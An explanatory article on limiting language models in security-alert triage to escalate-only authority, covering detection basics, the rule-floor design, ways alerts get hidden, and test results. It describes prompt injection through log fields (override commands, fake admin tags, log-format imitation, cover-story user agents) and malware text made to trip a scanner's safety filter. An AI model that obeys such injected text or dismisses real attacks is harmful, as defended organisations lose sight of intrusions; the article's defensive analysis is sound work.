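# Escalate-only authority for language models over rule-based security alerts

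## What happens to a security alert, and where does a language model come in?

Organisations that run large computer networks usually have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and handles alerts from detection tools. Many of these teams now use large language models to help sort the alerts. One way to limit such a model is escalate-only authority, which lets it raise an alert's severity or add findings but not close, suppress or downgrade anything that a fixed detection rule has raised. The reasons for this limit, and most of the objections to it, come from how a logged event becomes an alert and then receives a recorded verdict.

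### From a request to a verdict

Security alerts start from telemetry, the logs and event records that systems produce and detection tools read. A web server, for example, writes one line for every request it receives. The line below is invented, but it follows Apache's "combined" format. *Log Files*, part of the manual for this widely used web server, explains the format field by field.

```
203.0.113.7 - - [06/Oct/2026:03:12:44 +0000] "GET /download?file=../../../etc/passwd HTTP/1.1" 200 1843 "-" "AcmeScan/2.1 (authorised weekly test)"
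```

The log entry starts with the client's network address, followed by two identity fields (empty here; the second would hold a username), the time, and the request itself. The remaining fields are a status code, the size of the answer in bytes, the page the client claims to have come from (also empty), and the user agent, which is the name the client's software gives for itself. This client asked a download page for the list of user accounts on a Unix machine, a file well outside the download folder. Status 200 means that the server answered normally.

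Meanwhile, a detection tool examines the same request as it crosses the network. Suricata, an open-source detection tool, uses signatures to do this. According to Suricata's *Rules Format*, a signature has an action (such as "alert"), a header that specifies the protocol, addresses and direction of the traffic, and a list of options that give the details of the match. The manual's example matches web requests that use the GET method and have the word "rule" in their address. A signature for the request above would look for `/etc/passwd` in the address.

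This is deterministic detection, meaning that fixed code gives the same result on the same events. Some rules count or combine events, whereas a signature looks at a single one. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on the open-source tool Wazuh. One rule that fired there reacts to a single web request that ends in error 400, and another reacts to repeated errors of that kind from the same source.

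The rule, or the category it belongs to, gives the alert a severity, which ranks how urgently the team should handle it. The alert then joins a queue, usually in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, the database and dashboard where a SOC gathers its events. Triage is deciding which alerts in the queue to investigate, and in what order. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) uses the wider term "alert screening" for filtering, ranking, connecting and explaining alerts before an analyst acts on them.

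Larger SOCs divide the work into tiers. The first tier either closes an alert or escalates it to more experienced colleagues. An analyst who picks up the alert on the download request has at least three explanations to choose from:

- The company's own security scanner was testing the site, and the activity is harmless.
- An outsider tried to steal the file and failed, because the page answered with a polite "no such document", which many applications send with status 200.
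- The 1,843 bytes are the account list.

The log line would look the same in all three cases, so the analyst checks the scanner's real network address, the calendar of planned tests, other requests from the same client and, if it was saved, the content of the response. The analyst then records a verdict (benign, suspicious or malicious) and either closes the alert or escalates it.

### Why most alerts are harmless

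Most of the time the verdict is that nobody needs to do anything. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked it out for a small installation with assumed but plausible numbers. Suppose that the systems produce 100,000 events a day and that two of them are intrusions. Give the detector perfect sight, so that it catches both, and let it err on only one harmless event in a thousand. It will raise about 100 false alarms and two real ones:

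2 / (2 + 100) ≈ 2%

Even with a detector this good, only about one alert in fifty is a real attack. For two thirds of alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall a hundredfold, so that only one harmless event in 100,000 triggers an alert. That leaves one false alarm a day alongside two real ones. Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of real alerts, because attacks are so rare. At the lower false-alarm rate, about 58% of alerts would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of attacks. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detection system far more than its ability to detect attacks does, and he doubted that any real system could reach the required rate.

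Measurements from a working SOC are worse than his example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed more than 115 million network alerts that the SOC of an American supercomputing centre collected between 2018 and 2022. About one alert in ten thousand came from an attack that succeeded. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers. The data come from one research network that is unusually open to outside connections, and they leave out alerts from individual machines, so the exact shares shouldn't be applied to a bank, but the order of magnitude is useful.

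Benign triggers, which matter most for what follows, are alerts where the rule matched what its author wrote it to match, but the activity was legitimate for a reason the rule could not take into account. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 SOC practitioners, who attributed most of their false positives (alerts on harmless activity) to benign triggers. Their example was an alert on a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system depends on it. Earlier interviews had found, surprisingly, that SOC staff did not rate false positives as a serious problem. This may be partly because practitioners do not blame a tool for a correct match.

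The alerts that Tsegai and colleagues drew from recorded traffic are similar. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 433 came from a rule that fires when somebody logs in successfully to a mail server, and none of those were part of the attack.

More precise signatures can only partly solve this problem. No wording of the download rule can distinguish the company's scanner from a thief who sends the identical request. Telling them apart requires the test calendar, the scanner's address, or a colleague who remembers last week's ticket. Checking these sources is slow and repetitive, and involves a lot of reading.

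### What the model does

SOCs have started to use language models for this work. Older automation also adds context to alerts, but it follows a procedure set in advance. A model with access to search tools can choose its next query based on what the last one returned, which is closer to what an analyst does.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about what they use models for. The uses the practitioners rated both valuable and feasible mostly involved language, such as summarising reports on new threats and drafting incident reports. Many also found models helpful for explaining logs from unfamiliar equipment. They thought triage was feasible, but a majority preferred a model that assists the analyst to one that decides. A few had gone further. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000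 employees reported a deployed application that triages "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

About half of the participants could also imagine models raising alarms by themselves, but they were concerned about cost, since a SOC may generate millions of log entries a day, and about randomness in the models' output. One said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms". The detection rules therefore still generate the alerts, and the model works on those alerts.

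Commercial products have already gone further than these practitioners prefer. Elastic, which sells a SIEM system, added a triage workflow to version 9.5 of its security product in 2026. According to Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, the customer first picks the detection rules that the workflow will cover. When one of them fires, the workflow collects the alert's details, related alerts, their frequency and how the team resolved earlier cases. The model then classifies the alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive, and attaches a note with its confidence and reasons. Closing alerts automatically is a separate setting, off by default. If the customer turns it on, the workflow closes alerts that the model has classified as false positives with a confidence above a threshold the customer sets.

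Purple AI, from another security company, SentinelOne, does more than close alerts. It investigates them, reaches verdicts and carries out responses within limits that the customer's team sets beforehand. SentinelOne announced in August 2026 that the system handles more than 8,500 critical investigations a day (*SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, Help Net Security). This is the company's own count, and it covers investigations whether or not their verdicts were correct.

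A language model handling a security alert may summarise it, gather evidence, give a verdict or close it. The first three leave the alert in the queue, where an analyst can disagree with what the model wrote. Closing the alert removes it from the queue, so analysts have no occasion to review the model's decision.

### Who wrote the log line

The user agent in the invented log line is "authorised weekly test". A real scanner might well send such a string, but anyone else could too, because the client chooses its own user agent.

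The client supplied all the text between quotation marks in that line, which consists of the request with its URL, the referring page and the user agent. The server supplied the time, the status code and the size, and it took the network address from the connection, though that address may belong to an intermediate server. The username field holds the name the client offered. If the status code is 401, the server has not accepted the login, so the name is unverified. Apache warns in its current and older manuals that log files may contain text that came directly from the client.

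Explanatory text that an attacker adds to a request has little effect on a signature. The engine compares the address with a string, finds `/etc/passwd` and raises the alert, whatever the user agent contains. Attackers can avoid the alert by writing the request in a form that the rule does not cover. But if a rule checks only whether a string is present, no other text in the request can undo a match, because the engine has no step that takes explanations into account.

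A language model has such a step, and that is the reason for using one. The model receives the team's instructions and the contents of the log as a single text, and its output depends on all of it. It can recognise a benign trigger by taking into account a note about a planned test, but an outsider can write such a note to mislead it. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that an outsider places in a model's input to change what the model does or concludes.

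Pandey and Bhujang (2026) study prompt injection through logs in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They list user agents, web addresses, request bodies, domain-name queries and attempted usernames among the fields an attacker can fill. The defender's own logging delivers the injected text, whereas in most other settings the attacker has to plant it somewhere and wait for a user to fetch it. The same request contains both the attack and the text meant to make it look harmless. The attacker needs only to reach a public server that keeps logs, without a password or access to the internal network.

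The text can take several forms. The crudest is a command to ignore the model's instructions. Another is a message that appears to come from a colleague, with a tag like "[SOC ADMIN]" and a remark that the entry is on an approved list. A third imitates the log format, so that the record appears to end and a finished verdict of "benign" appears to follow. The string in the invented line is a cover story, meaning attacker-written text that makes malicious activity look authorised, and it does so without giving instructions, impersonating a colleague or imitating the log format. A filter that searches for commands would find nothing in it to remove. The SOC also cannot simply withhold these fields from the model, because the attack itself is in one of them. How often such text changes a verdict depends a good deal on the model, the task and the wording.

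### Two errors

A model that sorts alerts can escalate a harmless alert or close one about a real attack. An attacker can cause either mistake, but the model can also make it on its own.

With the first error, an analyst opens the alert, spends some minutes on it, finds the scanner listed in the test calendar and closes it. The error wastes the time of people who can complain, count the cases and get the setting changed.

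Nobody is in that position when the model wrongly closes an alert. As Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may get no further review. The model may have recorded its confidence and reasons, but an analyst with a full queue has little cause to look up a closed alert. The result is a lost attack, meaning an attack that a rule detected but that has no open alert after triage. The SOC may not know about the intrusion until other evidence reveals it, such as a second alert that somebody investigates or stolen data turning up elsewhere.

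People also ignore alerts about real attacks, and false alarms make this more likely. Axelsson expected that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the American retailer Target, whose new detection tool caught the attackers' malware in 2013. The company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, but the team there took no action, and the attackers went on to steal customers' card data. A SOC that gives its analysts too many harmless alerts will therefore miss attacks even if no model ever closes an alert.

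Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said ordinary SOC work had taught them to dread false positives. As they hand more of that work to language models, they said, they worry more about attacks that a model marks as harmless and nobody checks.

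## What exactly may the model change, and what may it not?

Under escalate-only authority, the model can read the logs, investigate and call an alert benign, but that verdict cannot lower the alert's severity or close it. To state this rule precisely, we need to order the severities, for instance none < low < medium < high < critical, where "none" means no finding. Verdicts are also ordered, from benign through suspicious to malicious, and a fixed table can convert them into severities, with "benign" becoming "none".

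### The definition

Let r be the severity that the detection rule gives and m the severity that the model gives. An ordinary program outside the model combines them:

```
final severity = max(r, m)
final findings = rule findings ∪ model findings
status         = closed only if an analyst or fixed code closes it
```

The maximum makes r the rule floor. If r is high, the alert stays high unless the model answers "critical". The union (∪) keeps every finding on either list, so the model can add findings but not delete them. Status needs its own line because a SIEM usually stores it separately from severity, and closing a critical alert removes it from the queue just as downgrading it to low would.

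The restriction applies only to the model, which is why the last line includes "fixed code." Elastic's own security team, for example, uses fixed queries to close obvious false positives before any model runs. An escalate-only design can keep such queries.

The mathematics comes from two papers on controlling AI agents, *Bounded Loops* and *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026). *One Gate Is Not Enough* relies on the fact that adding an element to a set never lowers its maximum, so a SOC could add more models without lowering any alert. The order of the checks doesn't matter, provided that no check rewrites what the others read. The detection rule therefore has to run on the raw event, never on a model's summary of it.

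*Bounded Loops* (2026) compares the errors from two ways of combining a fixed check with a model. If an item passes only when both accept it, adding the model cannot increase the number of bad items that pass, but it can increase the number of good items that fail. If acceptance by either one is enough, adding the model cannot increase the number of good items that fail, but it can let through bad items that the fixed check would have rejected. Escalate-only triage is the first case, because an event goes without an alert only if neither the rules nor the model found anything.

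### Five alerts

The invented cases below show how the definition works.

| Event | Rule | Model | Final severity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download request for the account list | high | high | high | open |
| The same request, with "authorised weekly test" as its user agent | high | benign | high | open |
| A single web request that ended in error 400 | low | high | high | open |
| A new administrator account at three in the morning | no rule fired | medium | medium | open |
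| Repeated failed logins | medium | no answer in time | medium | open |

When the model agrees with the rule, it changes nothing in the queue, but the analyst gets the evidence it collected.

An analyst has to close the "authorised weekly test" alert even if the model's request is right, which is a drawback of the design. The model may have found the scanner's real address and a matching entry in the test calendar, or it may have just relied on the user agent. The combining program cannot distinguish these cases, so the analyst reads the model's note, checks it and decides.

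Suppose the model looked up other requests from the client that triggered the error 400 and found that one had uploaded a program to the server. The rule's low severity was reasonable for a single failed request, but the model raised it because of the upload.

No rule fired for the new administrator account, so the finding has no minimum severity. Under a narrow reading of the definition, the model could withdraw it an hour later. The model could also return the error 400 to low if it ran again and rated it differently. A stricter version keeps an alert at the highest severity it has ever had until a person lowers it, because otherwise text in a later log could cause the model to withdraw its own finding. Every mistaken escalation then has to wait for an analyst, but the stricter version still seems the better default for anything an attacker might influence.

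### When the model gives no usable answer

tianpan.co's *LLMs in the Security Operations Center* (2026), a post on a personal blog, asks what happens to an alert when the model times out during a burst of thousands of events a minute. It might close, escalate or sit unhandled, and according to the post teams rarely test which. The definition settles it: a missing or invalid answer counts as "none", so the rule's severity stands.

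The record should still distinguish "not assessed" from "benign", because an analyst will read them differently. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a paper on models as judges of evidence, has a state similar to "not assessed". A separate controller can decline to act on the model's proposal, which the paper treats as a routing decision rather than a verdict.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for school and university networks. Its rule engine sets the severity and picks the response plan before the model runs. A parser and a validator then check the model's answer and replace unsupported fields with values from the rule engine or a knowledge base. If the model times out or returns something unusable, the administrator gets the stored guidance for that category of alert,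 and the severity doesn't change.

Defaults hidden in a parser can do damage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrote the instructions of another model that graded code from 1 to 5. The rewriting model once replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The grader's answers then contained no ratings, so the parser silently filled in a 3 for each. Because 3 was closer to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty guide. A triage parser that fills in "low" for a missing severity is harmless if the system takes the higher of the rule's and the model's severities, but very harmful if the model's value replaces the rule's.

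An attacker can also cause the failure on purpose. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) analyses a malicious software package whose file opens with text about classified weapons documents. The text is meant to trigger the safety filter around the model, so that the model refuses before it reports on the code underneath. In Cohen's tests, filters blocked every Claude setup and Gemini's API, but not Gemini's chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported the malware. Vendors will have changed their filters since June, but a scanner that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" would still pass a package like this one. Cohen advises treating a refusal as no result and continuing to run the detections that don't need a model.

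A spending cap can also leave alerts without an answer from the model. The triage system that Databricks describes stops processing a batch when estimated spending reaches a cap and records the remaining alerts as skipped. Those alerts are lost unless they stay open in a queue that somebody reads.

### Less obvious ways to lower an alert

A model that cannot change an alert's severity or status may still have other permissions that let it hide the alert. The definition implies that in all these cases the model may add information or make a proposal, but a person or fixed code takes any step that removes the alert from view.

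| Action | How it lowers the alert | Treatment under escalate-only authority |
|---|---|---|
| Merging it into a closed case | The alert takes on the case's closed status | The model may link the two; a merge reopens the case at the highest severity in it |
| Marking it as a duplicate | Another alert stands in for it | Fixed code compares set fields, such as rule and source, and accepts only an open alert as the original |
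| Snoozing it | It leaves the queue for a while | Only an analyst may snooze |
| Writing an exception | The rule stops raising alerts on matching events | The model may draft one; a person reviews and activates it |
| Editing the rule | Future alerts get a lower severity or never appear | The same as for an exception |
| Moving it down the queue | The severity stays, but analysts may never reach it | Fixed code sorts by final severity and then by age |

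Exceptions and rule edits need the most care because they act on alerts that don't exist yet. Datadog's *Severity Modifier Rules* describes a feature that lets customers lower the severity of all findings that match a condition, such as being on an isolated system. An account with permission to write these rules can downgrade thousands of findings without opening any of them.

There is no clean way to protect an alert's position in the queue. If the model raises forty medium alerts to critical, an alert that stays at high drops forty places. The maximum protects that alert's severity but not its position, which matters more once there are more alerts than analysts can handle.

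Lowering can also happen before an alert exists. Elastic ran a rule for suspicious file downloads on its own cloud machines for seven days. Fixed filters removed the known destinations, a model judged the three that remained, and none of them led to an alert that an analyst had to open. The model's judgement was part of the detection rule, so by the definition nothing had fired and there was no floor. This is a reasonable way to run a detection that would otherwise be too noisy to switch on, but adding a model to an existing rule in the same way would let the model suppress alerts that the rule already raises.

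Mandal, who writes for the security company Aurva, is unusually open about such gaps. *LLM Security Triage with Deterministic Guardrails* describes a system in which a model first sorts groups of signals into four treatments, one of which, "suppress", drops the group as noise. Later steps have strict checks in code. For example, the label "malicious intent" fails unless the evidence includes a sequence of events or an attacker-like signal. These checks mainly stop the model from exaggerating. The published description includes no comparable evidence test for "suppress", and in busy periods signals beyond a fixed cap never reach the model.

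Fixed code can have the same problem without any model. In tirith_core, part of a tool that checks commands before they run, *escalation.rs* allows escalation rules only one result, "block", so nobody can configure one to downgrade a verdict. But a separate filter for minor findings runs earlier and may lower the tool's ordinary verdicts. A team therefore has to trace an alert through the whole pipeline to check that nothing can lower it below the floor.

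### Why the limit belongs in code and permissions

The simplest way to restrict a model is to tell it in its prompt to be careful. Tsegai and colleagues do this in the test system that the mail-server alerts came from. They tell the model making the final decision that a false-positive verdict closes the alert, so before giving one it should either find evidence that explains the activity as benign or show that the alert's own content has no sign of an attack. Failing to find other threats nearby is not enough.

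This guidance is good and may well reduce wrong closures, but a prompt can't make it impossible for the model to close an alert. The model also reads the attacker's text, so both that text and the prompt affect its decision. Mandal likewise doesn't count a rule in his own system as enforced if it exists only in the prompt.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) shows how such limits can be enforced, using factory-style shift logs instead of security alerts. In the first prototype, the model wrote the entire summary. Every output was well-formed, but none had content in all the required sections. In the revised version, a program builds each record from the source, including its severity, and adds only the fields assigned to the model. If the model returns a different severity, the program ignores it and logs the attempt. A unit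 test checks that every output severity matches the source.

Microsoft's program copies the source's severity. An escalate-only version would instead use the higher of the source's severity and the model's, and its test would check that no severity came out lower than the source's. The log of attempted changes would be worth keeping, because a sudden run of attempts to lower alerts from one source could mean that something harmless has started triggering them, or that someone is writing text to influence the model.

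Such code controls only the changes that pass through it. Many triage agents have tools that query the SIEM, and some can also write to it. If the account behind them has permission to close alerts, the model can bypass the maximum with a single call. The account should be able to read telemetry, attach notes and submit a severity, but have no write access to status, exceptions or detection rules. Wahi's system has a similar design. The models that diagnose, draft and grade have no tools, and one coordinating component applies changes after fixed checks pass.

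### Two floors that leak

trusty-tools' *trusty-review 0.3.3*, a personal project that reviews changes to software, has published code very close to the definition. It ranks four verdicts (approve, approve with reservations, request changes, block), derives a floor from the findings and returns the stricter of the floor and the model's proposal. Its author added the floor after a calibration on 30 code changes in which the model had never chosen "block".

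The floor has gaps, though. An earlier rule approves the change if every finding has a confidence of 0.65 or less and none is serious, even if the model proposed something stricter. Two medium findings at 0.66 lead to "request changes", but lowering both confidences to 0.65 leads to approval. An answer of "unknown" also skips the floor and goes through unchanged. The model also supplies the findings, with their severities and confidences, so it lowers its own floor if it rates a serious flaw as minor. In a SOC, the floor has to come from a detection rule whose severity the model had no part in setting.

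AI.Sentinel's *Severity model* documents a system that lets its language model lower severity ratings. AI.Sentinel is a library that screens the traffic of AI applications for threats. An operator can set a minimum severity for a detector, for example so that every suspected jailbreak counts as at least high. The library applies this minimum before it asks the language model, which "may downgrade or upgrade" the result. As documented, then, the model can lower a rating below the operator's minimum.

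Swapping the two steps would fix most of this, but it might not fix all of it, because AI.Sentinel applies floors only to detections that have fired and leaves clean results unchanged. If the model could lower a detection to "none", a floor applied afterwards would not raise it.

Both projects illustrate how few lines the rule takes and how easily a neighbouring line undoes it, but neither shows that the rule catches more attacks. The comments in trusty-review describe the model's errors before the change and give no results from after it.

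### Similar designs with different authority

Huynh and colleagues give their model less authority than escalate-only triage does. It can explain an alert and suggest next steps, but it can neither raise nor lower the severity. An alert that the rule engine rates low stays low until an administrator reads the advice, even if the model recognises a break-in. This prevents false escalations by the model, but it also delays escalation when the model correctly identifies a serious attack that the rules underrate. In laboratory tests, the rule engine gave the planned severity and response in all 30 boundary cases, but this doesn't show whether the model's advice is good.

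Human-approved closure is harder to separate from escalate-only authority. tianpan.co recommends it for verdicts of medium confidence, where the model proposes an action and the analyst approves it with one click. The escalate-only rule formally allows this because a person sets the status, but whether that person really makes the decision depends on what they read before clicking. If an analyst approves fifty proposed closures at once, the model has in effect closed those alerts.

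The blog suggests measuring how often analysts overrule the model, and treats a rate near zero as a sign of rubber-stamping. It gives no data to support this. When nearly all alerts are harmless, a careful analyst would also agree with nearly every "benign" verdict, so a low rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Planting a few known attacks among the proposals would be a better test.

Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for moderating user posts, reverses the order of the model and the rules. The model first labels each post safe, review or block. Fixed rules then check for things like email addresses and can only tighten the label to "block". The program keeps the model's original reasoning for later audits.

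This design also takes a maximum, but it puts a floor under fewer items than escalate-only authority does. Under escalate-only authority, every alert that a detection rule raised has a floor, and only the alerts that the model added itself have none. Here, most posts match no hard rule, and for those the model's "safe" is final. If a SOC copied this design, with a model judging the whole queue and a few hard rules for the most sensitive servers, the model could close nearly everything else.

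Some tools limit the model's authority by type of finding. Scout, a code scanner, lets an optional model downgrade or dismiss findings from heuristics, but not those based on a database of known vulnerable components. pkg.go.dev's *llm* (2026) documents a similar reviewer, which may suppress only findings that the scanner rated lower-confidence. Suppressed findings stay in the output with a flag and a reason. If the model fails, has no code to read or reaches its limit of 200 reviews, the finding stands. Both tools resemble the confidence gate, which lets a model close some alerts under fixed conditions.

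SOC products often give the model more than escalate-only authority. In Wazuh's documentation, the model's verdict on an alert is either "escalate" or "suppress", and in Databricks' system it is "escalate", "monitor" or "close".

### Where the idea comes from

Escalate-only triage doesn't seem to have a founding paper. Within security operations, Pandey and Bhujang come closest. They recommend that a model's output on high-severity detections be advisory, and that a person review the case before anyone suppresses an escalation. They do not say that the model may raise alerts, and they leave lower severities open. tianpan.co proposes a weaker rule that lets a model close an alert automatically if a rule-based classifier agrees.

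The explicit statements come from neighbouring fields, and several date from June to September 2026. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the most restrictive verdict on an agent's action wins and obligations accumulate, so verdicts combine as a maximum and obligations as a union. Wahi puts the asymmetry most plainly: "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse". In his system, both the fixed checks and the grading model must approve a prompt change, so the model can block a change that the checks allow but cannot override their rejection. An undated personal project by hexisteme, described in *If an LLM Extracts the Inputs, Is Your Deterministic Score Really Deterministic?*, applies the same idea to a score where higher is better, so unverified information can lower the score but never raise it.

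These authors may well have arrived at the rule independently, since it is simple once someone decides which of the two errors is worse. For security alerts, that decision depends on how often a model allowed to close alerts closes one about a real attack.

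## How often does a model that may close alerts close real attacks?

In published tests, language models allowed to close alerts removed most of the harmless ones, but they also closed a large share of the alerts about real attacks, even when nobody tried to deceive them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted how many attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue as a result. The paper is a single-author preprint based on a simulated company network, so its rates are only a rough guide, but it follows each attack from the first logged event to the alerts that remain after triage.

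### Without an attacker's help

The simulated network is modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulated company's 200 employees, their devices and the company's services produce about 415,000 events a day. Some of these events come from 26 types of attack, and others from harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. Fixed code combines weak signals about the same person, device or service into alerts.

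The model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, plus background such as a person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. In the basic version, a "benign" label with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert, whatever risk the detection code assigned to it.

Canale tested this on a two-day run that contained 73 attacks after a 12-hour warm-up. The detection code found 39 of the attacks and raised 114 alerts, 49 of which were false positives. Two Google models then triaged the alerts separately: the small, cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting.

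| | No model | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives left per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Closed alerts, out of those that showed the model part of an attack | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Share of all 73 attacks still in the queue | 53% | 30% | 37% |

Both models closed about 90% of the false positives, which is why a SOC would use them. But flash-lite also dismissed 44% of the detected attacks, and Gemini 4 dismissed 31%.

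These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 39 attacks. The standard 95% intervals are about 19% to 46% for Gemini 4 and 29% to 59% for flash-lite, so this run alone can't establish that the larger model is safer. Flash-lite's results were similar on a larger set of alerts from three simulated worlds, where it closed 45% of the 186 alerts that concerned attacks and 93% of the 159 false positives.

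The models classified many real attacks as harmless even though the relevant events were in the input. They cited only events that were in the input, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. A check for made-up evidence is easy to automate, but it would not have caught these errors.

Background information about people and devices helped flash-lite keep attacks in the queue. The model left 30% of attacks there when it had this information and 21% when Canale removed it. The number of false positives stayed the same.

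Search tools had a less clear effect. An agent based on flash-lite that could look up further events kept 47% of the attacks in the queue, compared with 30% for flash-lite alone, but it left 18.7 false positives a day instead of 2.7. Much of that gain may come from closing fewer alerts. Reopening about half of flash-lite's closed alerts at random would bring back a similar number of false positives and nearly as many attacks.

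### Closed alerts and lost attacks

A model can close many more attack alerts than it misses attacks, because one attack often triggers several alerts. Suppose an intruder logs in from an unknown device, obtains a new credential and copies a database, and each step raises an alert. If the model closes two of the three alerts, it has made two errors, but an analyst can still find the intrusion through the third. If an attack raises only one alert, a single error is enough to miss it.

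One of Canale's variants sends rare, severe signals straight to the analysts and gives the rest to Gemini 4. The model closed 22 attack alerts, one more than in ordinary triage, so counting only closed alerts would make the variant look slightly worse, even though the number of attacks left without an alert fell from 12 to 9.

The share of closures that were correct, a figure that a product report might well quote, is more misleading still. Take an invented SOC with 10,000 alerts, of which ten concern ten separate attacks. A model closes 90% of the harmless alerts and four of the ten real ones:

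```
harmless alerts closed:  0.90 × 9,990 = 8,991
attack alerts closed:                       4
correct closures:        8,991 / 8,995 ≈ 99.96%
attacks lost:            4 / 10        = 40%
```

Both percentages describe the same model. Attacks are so rare that the first would stay above 99.8% even if the model closed all ten. To find out what its model misses, a SOC has to start from known attacks and check whether each still has an open alert.

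The same distinction changes how to read the results of Tsegai and colleagues, who tested GPT-4.1 on their sample of 1,247 alerts covering a recorded four-day intrusion. They gave the model search tools and tried five common designs for organising its work, which dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. The simplest design, which allowed up to three searches before a decision, did best. In the worst, the model wrote questions to check its draft verdict, answered them and then revised the verdict. This review corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

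These rates are at least as bad as Canale's if we count alerts, but the number of missed attacks could be zero. The alerts all belong to one campaign, and 220 of them come from two noisy scanning phases. Even the worst design left 67 attack alerts open, and an analyst who followed up any of them might have uncovered the rest. The alerts a SOC must not miss here are the two about the intruder gaining administrator rights, and two alerts are too few to estimate a rate.

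The study gives a plausible reason for many of the errors. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one search did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched for the wrong name or in the wrong hour. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. Dismissing an alert after an empty search is therefore usually correct, because most alerts are harmless.

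In a sixth design, one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, and a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third makes the final decision, and its prompt is the one that requires evidence before a dismissal. This system dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Three of the seven had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number. Another was one of the two alerts about administrator rights.

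So the high error rates depend on how the system gathers evidence and which model it uses. When the researchers ran the sixth design with five open-weight models on 54 attack alerts, one model dismissed none and another dismissed 91%. The model that dismissed none was less useful than this suggests, since more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless.

### Commands and false authority

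None of the attackers in these tests tried to influence the model. Pandey and Bhujang measured what happens when attackers write text addressed to it. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the analyst, and tested 48 conditions that combined four kinds of attacker text, four levels of defence and three tasks. For each condition, they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added attacker text to one field of every malicious entry.

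The table covers the first task, in which the model labels each entry. Each figure is the share of the 120 malicious entries that the model labelled benign.

| Attacker's text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted data | Marking and keyword filter | Marking and fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
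| Imitation of the log format | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Command made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Judging by the zeros in the first row, this model rarely mistook the entries for harmless ones on its own, which makes sense because they contained recognisable attacks such as commands inserted into a database query. The attacker's text therefore seems to account for almost all of the 68% in the second row. In Canale's simulation, by contrast, models closed many attack alerts without any such text, because the attacks there look much like legitimate work.

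Marking the fields as untrusted cut the success rate of false authority from 68% to 15%. Forcing the model to choose from a fixed set of answers then raised it to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the fixed format affects only the answer, after the model has read the false claim. Differences of less than 7 to 9 percentage points could be due to chance. The increase from 15% to 33% is well above that range, but the keyword filter's 22% is not clearly worse than the 15% from marking alone.

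Summaries were easier to distort than labels. Without a defence, text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict distorted 96% of the summaries. Marking the fields reduced this to 75%, and the other two defences reduced it to 27% and 38%. The undefended summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, but did not explicitly call it benign, so software that looks only for a "benign" label would have missed the distortion. Distorted summaries also affect SOCs that don't let a model close alerts, because their analysts still read what it writes.

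For the third task, recommending a response, the highest success rate was 39%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with the fixed answer format. These averages look low partly because two of the four kinds of text hardly ever worked, and an attacker would choose a kind that does.

These figures describe one small, older model reading synthetic logs, and the attackers could not revise their text after a failure. The figures may not hold for other models, as another result from the same study shows. The study's simple simulator of a language model, calibrated on earlier research into prompt injection, predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended model, but the real success rate was zero.

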